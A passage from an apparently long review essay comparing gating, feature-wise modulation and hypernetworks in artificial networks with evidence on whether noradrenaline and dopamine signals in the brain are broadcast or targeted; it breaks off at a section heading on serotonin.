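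All these methods require the tasks to look different. In an example from Serrà and colleagues, a network learns to tell birds from dogs, and then brown animals from black ones, using the same pictures. A photograph of a brown dog doesn't show which question is being asked, and I see no way for better statistics to fix this. The network would need an instruction or feedback on recent answers, and in ordinary testing it gets neither.

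### Capacity and transfer

If tasks shared no units and each took 20% of the network, five tasks would fill it. Random gates allow more tasks because they overlap, but accuracy declines gradually as tasks are added, for example from 95.4% at 100 tasks to 90.7% at 500. Learned masks use the network's capacity more efficiently. Serrà and colleagues could shrink a network trained on a single task to between 1% and 21% of its weights, depending on the task. If tasks shared no weights, the original network could then hold about a hundred of the easiest tasks but only four of the hardest.

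Dendritic gates add many weights to a network. Iyer and colleagues gave each neuron as many dendritic segments as there were tasks, so the designer has to know roughly how many tasks to expect. With 4,096 hidden neurons, 100 segments per neuron and 784 numbers in the context, the segments have about 321 million weights if fully connected. An ordinary network with the same number of hidden neurons has about 6 million.

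Keeping tasks apart makes it harder for learning one to help with another. Someone who can play the violin learns the viola quickly, but a network that used separate units for the two would have to learn the viola from scratch. Random gates leave some units in common, but related tasks share no more of them than unrelated ones. Masse and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably doesn't support transfer. In their ImageNet test, they worked around this by training the early layers on other photographs, freezing them, and gating only the later layers, so every task could use the same basic visual features. Serrà's method is a more general solution because new tasks can freely reuse old units, which lets related tasks share as much as is useful.

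### Do neuromodulators gate by context?

Masse and colleagues' gating uses 4,000 on-off settings per task, far more than neuromodulators could plausibly send as separate signals. A few chemicals could produce different patterns if neurons differed in their receptors. Four chemicals, each either high or low, would give 16 combinations, and each combination could silence a different set of cells. That might be enough to distinguish states such as hunger and alarm, but not a hundred tasks. Masse and colleagues suggest that the brain's task signals come from areas such as the prefrontal cortex, and *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems* proposes the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, as the selector.

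There is good evidence that the brain somehow separates tasks. *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing* describes a 2015 experiment in which Joseph Cichon and Wen-Biao Gan found that different motor tasks strengthened synapses on different dendritic branches in living mice. When they disabled somatostatin interneurons, a class of inhibitory cells, the tasks often activated the same branches, and learning one task disrupted the other.

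According to Etter, acetylcholine and noradrenaline act on another class of inhibitory cells, the VIP interneurons, which suppress the somatostatin interneurons and so free the dendrites to respond and learn. If so, a neuromodulator could plausibly determine when dendrites can change, while more specific inputs determine which ones do. However, Cichon and Gan's experiment doesn't show that neuromodulators select the branches.

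Goto, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromodulation—inspired gated associative memory networks*, studied what multiplicative modulators could do for memory more generally. An associative memory stores patterns of activity in its connections and recovers a whole pattern from a partial or noisy cue. In the standard version they used, retrieval collapses once the number of patterns exceeds about 13% of the number of neurons. In the gated version, a modulator controls how fast each neuron changes:

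rate of change = gate × (input − current activity)

If a neuron has an activity of 0.8 and an input of 0.2, its activity moves towards 0.2 at full speed when its gate is 1 and stays at 0.8 when its gate is 0.

With 400 patterns stored in 1,000 neurons, three times the usual limit, the ordinary network approached the right pattern, stayed near it for a while and then drifted away. The gated network had the same connections, but some of its neurons froze while it was close to the pattern and kept the others stable.

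However, below the usual limit, gating made retrieval slightly less accurate and made the final state depend on the quality of the cue, whereas an ordinary network below its limit corrects errors in the cue. Retrieval was permanent only with gates that closed completely. When the modulators were slower than the neurons, as they often are in brains, the benefit also required the gates to start out different from one another.

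Patterns in this model interfere because there are too many of them, whereas in the two-task example later training overwrites earlier weights. The model's gates follow the network's own activity instead of a task label, and they aren't a global state signal because each neuron has its own. The result supports the idea that modulators can protect a memory without changing any connections, but it provides little evidence about learning tasks in sequence.

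### Replay, adapters and large pretrained models

Replay stores some old examples and mixes them into later training, which restores the benefits of alternating between tasks. It needs no task labels at test time, but it requires storage and the right to keep the data. In Razavi Rohani and colleagues' comparison, the method with learned masks forgot less than replay alone but learned the newest tasks much worse than NeuMoSync. This again suggests that protecting old weights left too little room for new learning.

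Random gates are a poor fit for large pretrained models. Training has already put all the units to use, so silencing 80% of them would probably destroy more than learning a new task could. Developers often freeze the original weights instead and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each new task. Separate adapters can't overwrite one another. They take more storage than gates, though both are small relative to a large model. A typical adapter for a single layer of 2,000 by 2,000 weights might have 32,000 numbers, while Masse's gates for a whole task fit into 500 bytes.

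Like separate units, separate adapters don't share what they learn, and the system has to choose the right one. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (2023) combines gating with adapters by learning masks within shared adapter layers and predicting the task from the input. Systems like this use gating more to organise adapters than to replace them.

Recent work on language models also suggests selecting weights by content, without a task label. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues used a model with a large table of memory slots, only a few of which are active for each word. When the model learned new facts, they updated only the slots it used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. The model learned the new facts as well as it did with a low-rank adapter or with retraining of all the weights, but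 its score on an older set of questions fell by only 11%, compared with 71% for the adapter and 89% for full retraining. The adapter did badly because it stays switched on for the old questions too. A system that could switch the adapter off would keep the old answers intact, provided it could tell when a question called for the new facts.

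## Feature-wise modulation and hypernetworks

An on-off mask only determines whether a unit takes part in a task. Finer controls can also amplify a unit, reverse its response or shift its baseline, and the most detailed controls set its weights directly. Finer control requires the modulator to output more numbers and makes it harder to tell whether the modulator or the network it controls is solving the task.

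### A scale and a shift for each feature

Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, described a general way for one network to adjust another, which they called feature-wise linear modulation. A conditioning network reads a separate input and computes two numbers for each feature in a layer of the main network:

new activity = scale × activity + shift

Suppose three units in the main network respond to redness, cubes and metal, and an image sets their activities to 2, 3 and 1. A question can scale and shift these activities without changing the network's weights. A question about colour might produce scales of 1.5, 0 and 0.5 and shifts of 0, 0 and −1. The new activities are 3, 0 and −0.5, and if negative values are set to zero, only the redness unit stays active. A question about shape might produce scales of 0, 2 and 0 with no shifts, which gives 0, 6 and 0.

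Perez and colleagues tested the method on CLEVR, a collection of questions about computer-generated scenes, such as whether there are fewer yellow cylinders than yellow cubes. One network processed the question, and another processed the image as 128 feature maps, each a 14-by-14 grid. A feature's scale and shift were the same at all 196 positions. The image network had four modulated blocks of layers, so the question network produced 4 × 128 × 2 = 1,024 scales and shifts for each question. The error rate was 2.3%, compared with 4.5% for the best earlier method trained on the same kind of data.

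Many of the learned scales were near 0, which switches a feature off, but the full set ranged from −15 to 19, and 36% were negative. An ordinary gate between 0 and 1 cannot amplify or reverse a feature. When Perez and colleagues limited the scales to that range, accuracy on held-out questions dropped from 97.4% to 95.9%.

They also took the fully trained network and replaced every scale with its average, so that the scales no longer depended on the question. Accuracy fell by 65.4 points. Doing the same to the shifts lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. The trained network relied on its scales, but a network can learn the task almost as well without them. One trained from the start with shifts alone lost only 1.5 points.

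### What multiplication adds

If shifts alone do nearly as well, why multiply? *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them* (Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) compares multiplication with the usual way of supplying context, which is to append it to the input. In a single layer, appended context only shifts each unit's total by an amount that does not depend on the input.

Suppose the input x and the context z are each 1 or −1, and the output should be x when z is 1 and −x when z is −1. Multiplying x by z gives this output, but an additive layer, which outputs a function of x plus a function of z, cannot. Its outputs for (x, z) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) must have the same sum as its outputs for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), while the task requires the first pair to sum to 2 and the second to −2.

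A hidden layer gets around this. Four units that output zero for negative totals can together compute (|x + z| − |x − z|)/2, which is correct for every x between −1 and 1. Outside that range it fails. For x = 3 and z = 1, it gives 1 instead of 3. An ordinary network with more units can cover a wider range, approximating multiplication piece by piece. Shifts could work in the CLEVR network for a similar reason. Its units also output zero for negative totals, so a large negative shift sets a feature to zero, just as a scale of 0 does.

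Jayakumar and colleagues proved that adding multiplicative layers to a network enlarges the set of functions it can represent. The larger set includes x², which piecewise-linear networks can't represent exactly. The proof matters little in practice because, as they point out, adding an exotic activation function would also enlarge the set. Their comparison of parameter counts is more useful. When the task was to gate one input by another, the number of parameters needed seemed to grow exponentially with input size for an ordinary network with one hidden layer, but only quadratically for the multiplicative network. The ordinary network was better at adding two inputs.

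An agent whose last layer multiplied its activity by a learned context reached 73% of the human score on 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world. This matched the best earlier method, which was more complicated. The agent did at least as well when it computed the context from its own memory as when it received the task's label. This form of conditioning can therefore sometimes avoid the need for a task label, which is a limitation of Masse and colleagues' gates.

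Scaling also preserves the ratios between a unit's responses, whereas adding changes them. If a neuron fires 10 spikes to one image and 20 to another, adding 10 to both gives 20 and 30, which lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.5. *GAIN* (2026) uses this property of scaling to adapt trained models to new kinds of data. It also points out that multiplying a unit's activity by a factor has the same effect on the next layer as multiplying all its outgoing weights by that factor. A thousand scaling factors can therefore change a million weights, but only in a thousand independent ways.

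### Networks that write weights

A hypernetwork removes that limit by producing a separate value for every weight of the main network from a code, which is a short list of numbers. During training, backpropagation carries the main network's errors through those weights into the hypernetwork, which is the only part that learns. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) recounts that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a network in 1992 that makes context-dependent changes to another network's weights.

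*HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) introduced the term "hypernetwork". In the paper's first experiment, a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters turned a code of four numbers into 12,544 weights for a network that classified handwritten digits. That network's accuracy was 99.24%, compared with 99.28% when the weights were trained directly. The code was fixed after training, so the main network used the same weights for every image, and the hypernetwork compressed those weights without modulating them.

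Ha and colleagues also built a recurrent version whose weights could change at every time step. Generating whole matrices from a code of N numbers took N times as much memory as an ordinary recurrent network, which they found was "often not practical", so they had the hypernetwork rescale the rows of one stored matrix instead. Rescaling a row multiplies everything that one unit receives through that matrix by a single number, which is the scale in feature-wise modulation.

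### One short code per task

Generating a whole set of weights is more practical when the weights change only between tasks. Von Oswald, Henning and colleagues (2019) did this in *Continual learning with hypernetworks* to counter catastrophic forgetting. Their hypernetwork regenerates each task's weights from a code specific to that task.

In the two-task example from the previous section, training on task B changed the first weight from 0.5 to −0.5 and ruined performance on task A. Suppose a hypernetwork instead computes the first weight as 0.5 − c and the second as 0.5, where c is the code. A code of 0 gives the weights for A and a code of 1 gives the weights for B, so no single set of weights has to work for both tasks.

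The hypernetwork can still forget, because learning a new task changes its own weights. Von Oswald and colleagues prevent this in three steps:

1. For a new task, adjust a new code and the hypernetwork together to reduce the error.
2. At each update, regenerate the weights for all the earlier codes, and penalise any difference from the weights those codes gave before the new task began.
3. Store the finished code.

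The method stores no old data and, unlike elastic weight consolidation, leaves individual weights in the hypernetwork free to change as long as its outputs for old codes stay the same. For 100 tasks and a main network with 100,000 weights, keeping a separate copy of the main network for each task would require storing 10 million numbers. A hypernetwork with 100,000 weights and a ten-number code per task would require 101,000.

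A hypernetwork that small can't produce all the target network's weights at once. If its last hidden layer had just ten units, connecting them to 100,000 outputs would take a million weights in the hypernetwork itself. Instead, it produces the target weights in chunks, using a second code to identify each chunk.

On 100 shuffled-digit tasks, the hypernetwork lost very little accuracy on old tasks. Accuracy declined gradually with synaptic intelligence, and a version of elastic weight consolidation made the network too rigid to learn new tasks well. On a sequence of photograph tasks, the hypernetwork forgot almost nothing and learned later tasks better than when it was trained on them from scratch. When each of five tasks was to distinguish one pair of digits, a code of two numbers per task was enough.

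The method still depends on identifying the task correctly. When the task label was given, accuracy on the pairs of digits was 99.8%. When the system had to identify the task itself, by trying each code and keeping the most confident answer, accuracy fell to 69.5% in the hardest version of the test. *Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* (2025) extends the method by guiding the codes with estimates of how much one task helps with another, but it also generates weights from a code for each task.

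### How much the modulator sends

The designs can be put in order by how many numbers reach a layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others.

| Control | Numbers sent | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| One gain | 1 | All units together |
| A scale for each unit | 1,000 | Each unit's strength |
| Feature-wise modulation | 2,000 | Each unit's strength and baseline |
| A generated adapter of rank 8 | 16,000 | Eight patterns of weight change |
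| Full hypernetwork | 1,000,000 | Every weight separately |

A single gain has all four marks of a global state signal. *Plug-and-Play Homeostatic Spark* (2025) uses such a gain while training networks of spiking units. After each pass through the data, a controller checks how much the error on held-out examples has improved and how active the network is. It raises the gain, making every unit harder to fire, if progress has stalled and activity is high, and lowers it if progress is good and activity is low. The gain is one number that reaches every controlled unit, changes once per pass, and contains no information about any particular example.

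A full hypernetwork is a second network that generates all of the main network's weights. The main network has no learned weights of its own, so everything the system has learned is stored in the hypernetwork. This is true even when the hypernetwork's input is a code of only two numbers, because the code acts as a task label that selects a stored solution, and that solution is the full set of a million generated weights.

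Feature-wise modulation can act as a global state signal or convey content, depending on what the scales and shifts contain. In the CLEVR system they encode the question, which is content, so they aren't a global state signal. But the image network also does a significant part of the processing. Perez and colleagues showed this by keeping the image network unchanged and retraining only the question network on questions that people had written to be hard for a robot. Accuracy on those questions rose from 56.6% to 75.9%.

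Von Oswald and colleagues doubt that a brain could implement a full hypernetwork, because a signal would have to change all the connections in an area. They suggest that a biological version would send lower-dimensional modulatory signals instead. Several groups have built networks that use such signals.

### Designs modelled on neuromodulators

*Introducing Neuromodulation in Deep Neural Networks to Learn Adaptive Behaviours* (Vecoven, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) describes a design that imitates how one chemical affects neurons differently depending on their receptors. A modulatory network sends the same short signal to every neuron, and each neuron has trained sensitivities that turn the signal into a slope and an offset for its response.

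Suppose the signal is (1, 0.5), and two neurons have slope sensitivities of (1, −1) and (−1, 4). Their slopes are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and −1 + 2 = 1. If the second number in the signal rises to 1, the slopes become 0 and 3, so the first neuron stops responding to its input and the second responds three times as strongly. With a signal of four numbers, a layer of 1,000 neurons needs 8,000 sensitivities. A linear hypernetwork that turned the same signal into a million weights would need four million sensitivities.

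Vecoven and colleagues compared the design with an ordinary recurrent network of almost the same size on three tasks of their own. In the simplest, an agent had to hit a target whose displayed position was off by a hidden amount, fixed for each episode. Over 15 training runs, the modulated agent learned faster and ended with an average reward of 4,534, close to the 4,679 an ideal learner would get.

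In this task the signal behaved like a state. It fluctuated at first, then settled at a level that depended on the hidden error and stopped varying with the agent's observations. In a third task, with one rewarding and one harmful target, the signal also seemed to reflect the agent's situation from moment to moment. The architecture limits how many numbers the signal has but not how fast they change, so training determines whether the signal stays a slow state or carries content.

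*Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues, 2021) adds modulatory units to every layer of an agent's network. These units receive the same input as the layer's ordinary units and multiply each ordinary unit's summed input by a number between −1 and 1. Agents with modulatory units adapted about as well as standard agents on simple tasks and better on harder ones, but each comparison used only three runs. Because the multiplier is computed separately for each unit and each input, the method is closer to ordinary gating than to neuromodulation in the brain.

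Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues, in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* (2024), applied a low-dimensional signal to connections instead of neurons. They built the recurrent weight matrix as a sum of a few patterns, and a small modulatory network scaled each pattern. In a network of 1,000 neurons with three patterns, three numbers could change a million weights in a coordinated way. The modulated networks learned faster and generalised better than unmodulated networks with the same kind of weight matrix. Costacurta and colleagues also showed mathematically that this scaling can produce the gates that recurrent networks such as LSTMs use to hold information. *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics* (2024) describes a related network, in which a context signal both biases the neurons and changes a few patterns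 of connections.

In the newest test, reported in *Input-dependent Neuromodulation Enhances Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Hardware*, Mehta, AlKilany and colleagues (2026) set up a network of 60 neurons with fixed random connections on an analogue neuromorphic chip. They trained a modulator in software to adjust three gains every 40 milliseconds while the network processed a recording of the word "five" or "nine". Two gains acted on the chip, and the third acted on the software units that read out the answer. Over five such networks, average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 88.6%.

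Some of that improvement came from training the readout for longer. With extra readout training but no modulation, accuracy reached 83.9%, and the remaining 4.7-point advantage of modulation was not statistically significant. Mehta and colleagues put more weight on two other controls. Holding the gains at their average lowered accuracy by 18.8 points, and using gains from another recording lowered it by 14.1. But both controls used a readout trained with changing gains, much as the CLEVR test used a network that had learned to rely on its scales. With constant gains, accuracy was slightly below that of the original, unmodulated network, so at least part of the loss probably came from the mismatch between the readout and the substituted gains.

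The modulator might also have done the word recognition itself. It received the sound as well as the network's activity, and it had about 21,000 weights, compared with roughly 2,100 connections on the chip. A choice between two words is a single bit, which even one gain could convey by going up for "five" and down for "nine". Low-dimensional gains therefore don't rule out that the modulator did the recognition. Swapping gains only between recordings of the same word would help test this. If accuracy stayed high, the gains would probably be carrying the answer, and if it fell, they would be adapting to the details of each recording.

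### Image generators and the debt to neuroscience

Feature-wise modulation is now common in image generators, where it is usually called adaptive normalisation. A normalisation layer brings its activities to a standard average and spread, then applies a scale and a shift. In an adaptive layer, another input sets the scale and shift, which would otherwise be fixed after training.

The diffusion transformer, which William Peebles and Saining Xie introduced in 2022, is an influential example of feature-wise modulation. To generate an image, it starts from random noise and removes a little at each step. The current noise level and the kind of object requested determine six numbers for every feature in every layer, including scales and shifts. In the largest version, which has 28 layers of 1,152 features, this makes 193,536 numbers per step. Peebles and Xie found that this method produced better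 images than supplying the same information as extra input or through attention.

Most of those numbers are a poor guide to the signal's complexity, because they are all determined by one noise level and one label. The noise level is a good artificial example of a global state signal because it is a single number that reaches every layer, stays the same while the network processes the whole image, and changes how the network treats the image's content. The label describes the content itself. Stable Diffusion 3, published in 2024, combines a summary of the text prompt with the noise level to set the scales and shifts, and uses attention to pass information from the individual words to the image.

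Hypernetworks have a smaller role. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) reports that early hypernetworks mainly generated all the weights of compact networks, and that later ones generate a wider range of outputs. For example, in Text-to-LoRA (2025), Rujikorn Charakorn and colleagues trained a hypernetwork to generate an adapter for a language model from a description of the task. Steering is a simpler technique that adds a chosen vector to a language model's activations, shifting them without scaling them.

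Neither feature-wise modulation nor the hypernetwork came from research on neuromodulators. Perez and colleagues present their method as a generalisation of conditional normalisation, and *Visual Reasoning with Multi-hop Feature Modulation* (2018) traces it to image stylisation, where one network can produce images in many styles by using a separate set of scales and shifts for each. Ha and colleagues took inspiration from evolutionary computing and compared the hypernetwork to a genotype and the main network to the organism it produces. There may be a more distant connection, since Jayakumar and colleagues note that researchers discussed multiplicative interactions in the 1980s, when work on neural networks was closely tied to psychology and brain science.

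*GAIN* claims that its link to gain modulation in the brain is more than an analogy, because scaling activities and scaling weights are mathematically the same. That equivalence holds for any network, so it isn't evidence that one field borrowed from the other. Engineers and evolution may have arrived at the same solution separately, since changing a unit's strength takes one number and rewriting its connections takes thousands. Razavi Rohani and colleagues, who did start from neuroscience, liken the offsets in NeuMoSync to background activity that reflects the brain's overall state, but call the connection "qualitative and illustrative".

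## Whether the brain's signals are broadcast or targeted

Neuroscientists have to discover how many different signals a neuromodulator system sends to the rest of the brain, whereas an engineer chooses how many a modulator sends to an artificial network. A signal is broadcast if every recipient gets the same signal at the same time, and targeted if different recipients get different signals. Researchers long assumed that neuromodulators broadcast. Breton-Provencher, Drummond and Sur (2021) note in *Locus Coeruleus Norepinephrine in Learned Behavior* that researchers treated the locus coeruleus as a uniform nucleus that released noradrenaline evenly from the forebrain to the spinal cord. In the classical view, dopamine also sent a single number, the prediction error δ, to the whole brain.

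### Four claims in one word

The word "broadcast" combines four claims that need separate evidence.

| Claim | What it says | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wide reach | The system's axons go to most of the brain | Axons miss a region, as noradrenaline's largely miss the striatum |
| Synchrony | The system's neurons fire together | Different neurons respond to different events |
| Uniform release | The chemical's level rises and falls alike everywhere | Local circuits change how much comes out or how fast it clears |
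| Uniform effect | Every recipient responds in the same way | Cells have different receptors |

Striatal cells with D1-like receptors and those with D2-like receptors respond to the same dopamine pulse in opposite ways, so dopamine certainly doesn't affect all its targets uniformly. Different responses therefore don't prove that a system sent different signals.

Most neuromodulatory systems reach much of the brain, but each of their neurons may reach only a small part of it. Such a system can send different signals to different regions unless its neurons always fire together, in which case every region gets the same signal.

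### One noradrenaline dataset, two answers

Su and colleagues tested both the reach and the synchrony of neurons in the mouse locus coeruleus. Together, the 132 neurons they traced covered all the regions the whole system reaches, but most had one main destination. Neurons that projected to the forebrain tended not to project to the brainstem and spinal cord, and vice versa. Others projected mainly to the cerebellum. A neuron's destination depended on its position in the nucleus. The upper part supplied the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory bulb, and the lower part supplied the hindbrain and spinal cord.

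There are no sharp borders between these groups. Su and colleagues measured gene activity in 4,743 noradrenaline neurons and found that a single cluster described them best, with gradual variation along nearly the same top-to-bottom axis. The targeting is also coarse. Once an axon reached its main destination, it spread through a large volume without clearly favouring any part of it. In the cortex, single neurons spread into neighbouring areas rather than into distant areas with related functions. With this anatomy, the cortex and the spinal cord could receive different signals, but two neighbouring patches of cortex are much less likely to.

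The team then recorded 241 noradrenaline neurons while mice chose between two water spouts after a go cue. Of these, 240 shared a response to the cue, firing at a higher rate in the 300 milliseconds after it than in the two seconds before it.

The neurons differed in how they responded to other events in the same trials. Those that fired more when a mouse switched spouts tended to lie in the upper part of the nucleus, and those that fired more when it stayed with the same one tended to lie in the lower part. Background firing was higher before trials in which the mouse ignored the cue, and this difference was largest in the lower part. When the outcome arrived, some neurons followed the reward prediction error, firing more for reward and less if the mouse had expected it. Others fired when no reward came, whatever the mouse had expected.

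Su and colleagues checked what reaches the cortex by recording from noradrenaline axons in a frontal area that mice need for this task. In seven mice, activity in these axons followed the reward prediction error and was higher on switches. Neurons identified as projecting to the cortex showed the same bias. Dopamine neurons carry a similar error signal to the basal ganglia but, in rodents, send comparatively few axons to the cortex. Su and colleagues therefore propose that noradrenaline and dopamine supply complementary teaching signals to the two structures. If they are right, dopamine is not the only chemical that carries δ, which is another difficulty for a scheme that assigns one quantity to each chemical.

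The same neurons can be both synchronised and specialised. Suppose the go cue raises every neuron's firing by 5 spikes a second. An unexpected reward then adds 3 spikes a second in a neuron that projects to the cortex and none in one that projects to the spinal cord, while a missing reward adds 2 in the spinal-projecting neuron only. One number describes both neurons' responses to the cue, but describing their responses to the outcome takes two. An experimenter would therefore conclude that the system broadcasts its signals if they looked only at the go cue, or that it targets them if they looked only at outcomes.

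Both components are messier in the data than in this example. Position explained only about 17% of the variation in neurons' preference for switching or staying, and a method that predicted each neuron's preference from its nearest neighbours did no better than chance. The count of 240 for the shared component comes from averages over many trials, so it shows that nearly all the neurons respond to the cue but does not show that their activity rises and falls together from one trial to the next.

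*Distinct ensembles in the noradrenergic locus coeruleus are associated with diverse cortical states* (2022) measured timing more directly. It divided locus coeruleus neurons into ensembles, groups that tend to fire together, and compared 790 pairs of ensembles. Activity was significantly correlated in 64% of the pairs, and in 53% the correlation peaked with no delay. Wiring is one explanation for this partial synchrony. According to *Cellular composition and circuit organization of the locus coeruleus of adult mice* (2023), direct electrical connections join mostly close neighbours of the same type, in pairs or small clusters. These connections could synchronise a cluster, but synchronising the whole nucleus would depend mostly on shared inputs.

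### Dopamine and different time horizons

Temporal difference learning uses one discount factor, γ, and produces one prediction error, δ. In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested whether dopamine in three parts of the rat striatum fits this model. They used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine as rats poked their noses into ports that sometimes delivered a sugar pellet.

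In all three parts of the striatum, the click of the food dispenser triggered less dopamine release when rewards had recently been frequent, as a prediction error should. But the parts differed in how long a stretch of past rewards affected the release. The stretch was shortest in the dorsolateral striatum, which helps to control quick movements, longer in the dorsomedial striatum, and longest in the ventral striatum.

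The regions differed in the same order when rats anticipated a reward. Mohebi and colleagues trained five rats on tones that announced a pellet after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. In the ventral striatum, the response to the 0.6-second tone was only slightly smaller than the response to an immediate pellet. In the dorsolateral striatum it was much smaller, so a delay of about half a second removed much of the reward's value there.

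A long horizon makes it harder to tell cues apart. In another of their experiments, tones signaled a 75%, 25% or 0% chance of a pellet, and a quarter of the trials delivered a pellet with no tone, so the average was half a pellet per trial. For a learner that looks one trial ahead, the best and worst tones are worth 0.75 and 0 pellets. For a learner that looks 20 trials ahead, they are worth 10.25 and 9.5, because the other 19 trials bring an average of 9.5 pellets either way. The difference is still 0.75 pellets, but it is much harder to notice between such large values. Dopamine signals indeed took longer to differ between the tones in the ventral striatum than in the dorsomedial striatum.

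Some of this variation may arise after the neurons have fired. The dorsolateral striatum clears dopamine faster, although Mohebi and colleagues think this can't explain all the differences in timing. They also note that dopamine release in the ventral striatum can change while dopamine neurons' firing stays the same, so release can differ between regions even when the neurons fire in synchrony.

In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) found similar variety among single dopamine neurons in mice. They estimated each neuron's discount factor in two tasks. The estimates were correlated between tasks, which suggests that the discount factor is a property of the cell rather than the situation.

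A learner that uses several discount factors can work out both the delay and the size of a reward, which it can't do with only one. A reward of 10 that is three steps away is worth 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25 at γ = 0.5 and 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 at γ = 0.9. A learner with only the second value can't tell this reward from one of 9 that is two steps away, which is also worth 7.29. A learner with both values can divide 7.29 by 1.25 to get 5.832, which is (0.9/0.5)³, and the exponent is the delay. The size of the reward doesn't affect this ratio, since a reward of 20 at the same distance would double both values. The learner can then find the size by dividing 1.25 by 0.5³.

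Masset and colleagues point out that the ratio can give the delay even before learning is complete. If both values have risen only halfway from zero, they are 0.625 and 3.645, and the ratio is still 5.83. This works only if both values started from the same baseline and were learned at the same speed. Two discount factors are not enough when several rewards arrive at different times, but a larger set can in principle recover the whole schedule. In practice, noise limits this method. A reward of 10 that is ten steps away is worth only 0.01 at γ = 0.5, so a small error in that value would spoil the calculation.

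In one simulation, an agent with little experience had to make good choices both near a large reward and far from it. A low discount factor (γ) reduced the reward's value to almost nothing when the agent was far away, while a high γ added noise from the small random rewards beyond it when the agent was close. The best agent with a single γ chose correctly 83% of the time, and an agent with two reached 94%.

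Mixed horizons may also explain why people and animals discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. With a single γ, value falls by the same fraction at every step. The average of the values from γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 falls by 30% over the first step but only 10% between the tenth and eleventh, because by then the short-horizon value has almost disappeared.

Dopamine neurons also seem to differ in how strongly they respond to good surprises relative to bad ones. Will Dabney and colleagues proposed this in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), with supporting evidence from recordings in mice. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A learner that adjusts its estimate equally for good and bad surprises settles at 5. One that adjusts three times as strongly for good surprises settles at 7.5, and one that adjusts three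 times as strongly for bad ones settles at 2.5. If the reward were always 5, all three would settle at 5, so the spread between their estimates indicates how variable the reward is. A reward of 6 would be worse than expected for the learner at 7.5 and better than expected for the other two.

Neurons can differ from one another without their signals being targeted. If neurons with short and long horizons, or optimistic and pessimistic ones, sent their axons to every region in the same proportions, every region would get the same mixture. Targeting requires different regions to receive different signals. Mohebi and colleagues' gradient is evidence of this for time horizons, but differences between single neurons are evidence of targeting only if researchers also establish where those neurons project.

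### Prediction errors that are not about reward

Dopamine seems to carry a different kind of error in the tail, or rear end, of the striatum. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. Dopamine in the ventral striatum responded to reward, while dopamine in the tail rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site and barely responded to the outcome.

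This signal shrank as the mice learned the task, even after allowing for changes in speed and turning, so it did not reflect movement alone. Greenstreet and colleagues interpret it as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. For example, if a mouse turns left after a low sound 90% of the time, a left turn after that sound gives an error of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If white noise replaces the sound and the mouse is equally likely to turn either way, the same turn gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. When the team made this replacement, the dopamine response to the familiar movement grew, consistent with their interpretation.

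Activating the dopamine input to the tail of the striatum when mice acted on a sound biased them towards repeating that action, while the same activation in the ventral striatum had no detectable effect on choice. Action prediction errors alone can't teach an animal which option is rewarded, because they strengthen whatever it does, much as plain Hebbian learning does in a maze. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that reward prediction errors first guide the animal to the right choice and that action prediction errors then turn the choice into a habit.

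Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found dopamine prediction errors that concerned neither reward nor action. Rats heard neutral cues in fixed pairs, A before B and C before D, with no food. At first, dopamine rose about equally to all four cues. The responses declined over the next trials, but those to B and D declined faster and further because A and C predicted those cues. When the researchers reversed the order in five other rats, the responses to B and D returned at once. Loss of novelty can't explain that, since the rats had heard the cues as often as before.

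These results complicate the idea that δ is a reward signal, but they partly support the idea that brain regions share a signal. Dopamine behaved similarly in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum, although it changed more slowly in the latter. A three-factor rule would still have trouble if a single number represented every kind of surprise. If an unexpected tone released as much dopamine as an unexpected pellet, the rule would reinforce whatever the animal did before the tone. Something else, perhaps a cell's other inputs, would have to indicate what the error was about.

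Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, measured how much the mixture varies between regions. They recorded dopamine in four places at once in seven mice: the dorsal striatum, the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex. The mice received expected or unexpected water, no water after a tone that usually predicted it, or an unpleasant puff of air. The researchers modelled each region's response as

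dopamine = a × sensory intensity + b × reward prediction error

The weight on intensity, a, didn't differ significantly between regions, but the weight on prediction error, b, was larger in the two striatal regions. Suppose unexpected water has an intensity of 0.5 and an error of 1, and an air puff has an intensity of 1 and an error of −1. If a is 1 and b is 0.8, water releases 1.3 units of dopamine and the puff releases 0.2. If b is 0.2 instead, water releases 0.7 and the puff releases 0.8. The recordings showed the same pattern. Air puffs raised dopamine in every region, but less than water did in the striatum and more than water did in the prefrontal cortex.

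This model accounts for dopamine in four regions using two shared numbers and a fixed pair of weights for each region. That is more than a single broadcast signal but much less than a separate signal for every recipient. The two numbers are hard to separate because the air puffs were both the strongest stimuli and the worst outcomes. However, the differences between regions remained when Bouchard and colleagues repeated the analysis without assigning any prediction error to the puffs.

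### Serotonin in two areas of cortex

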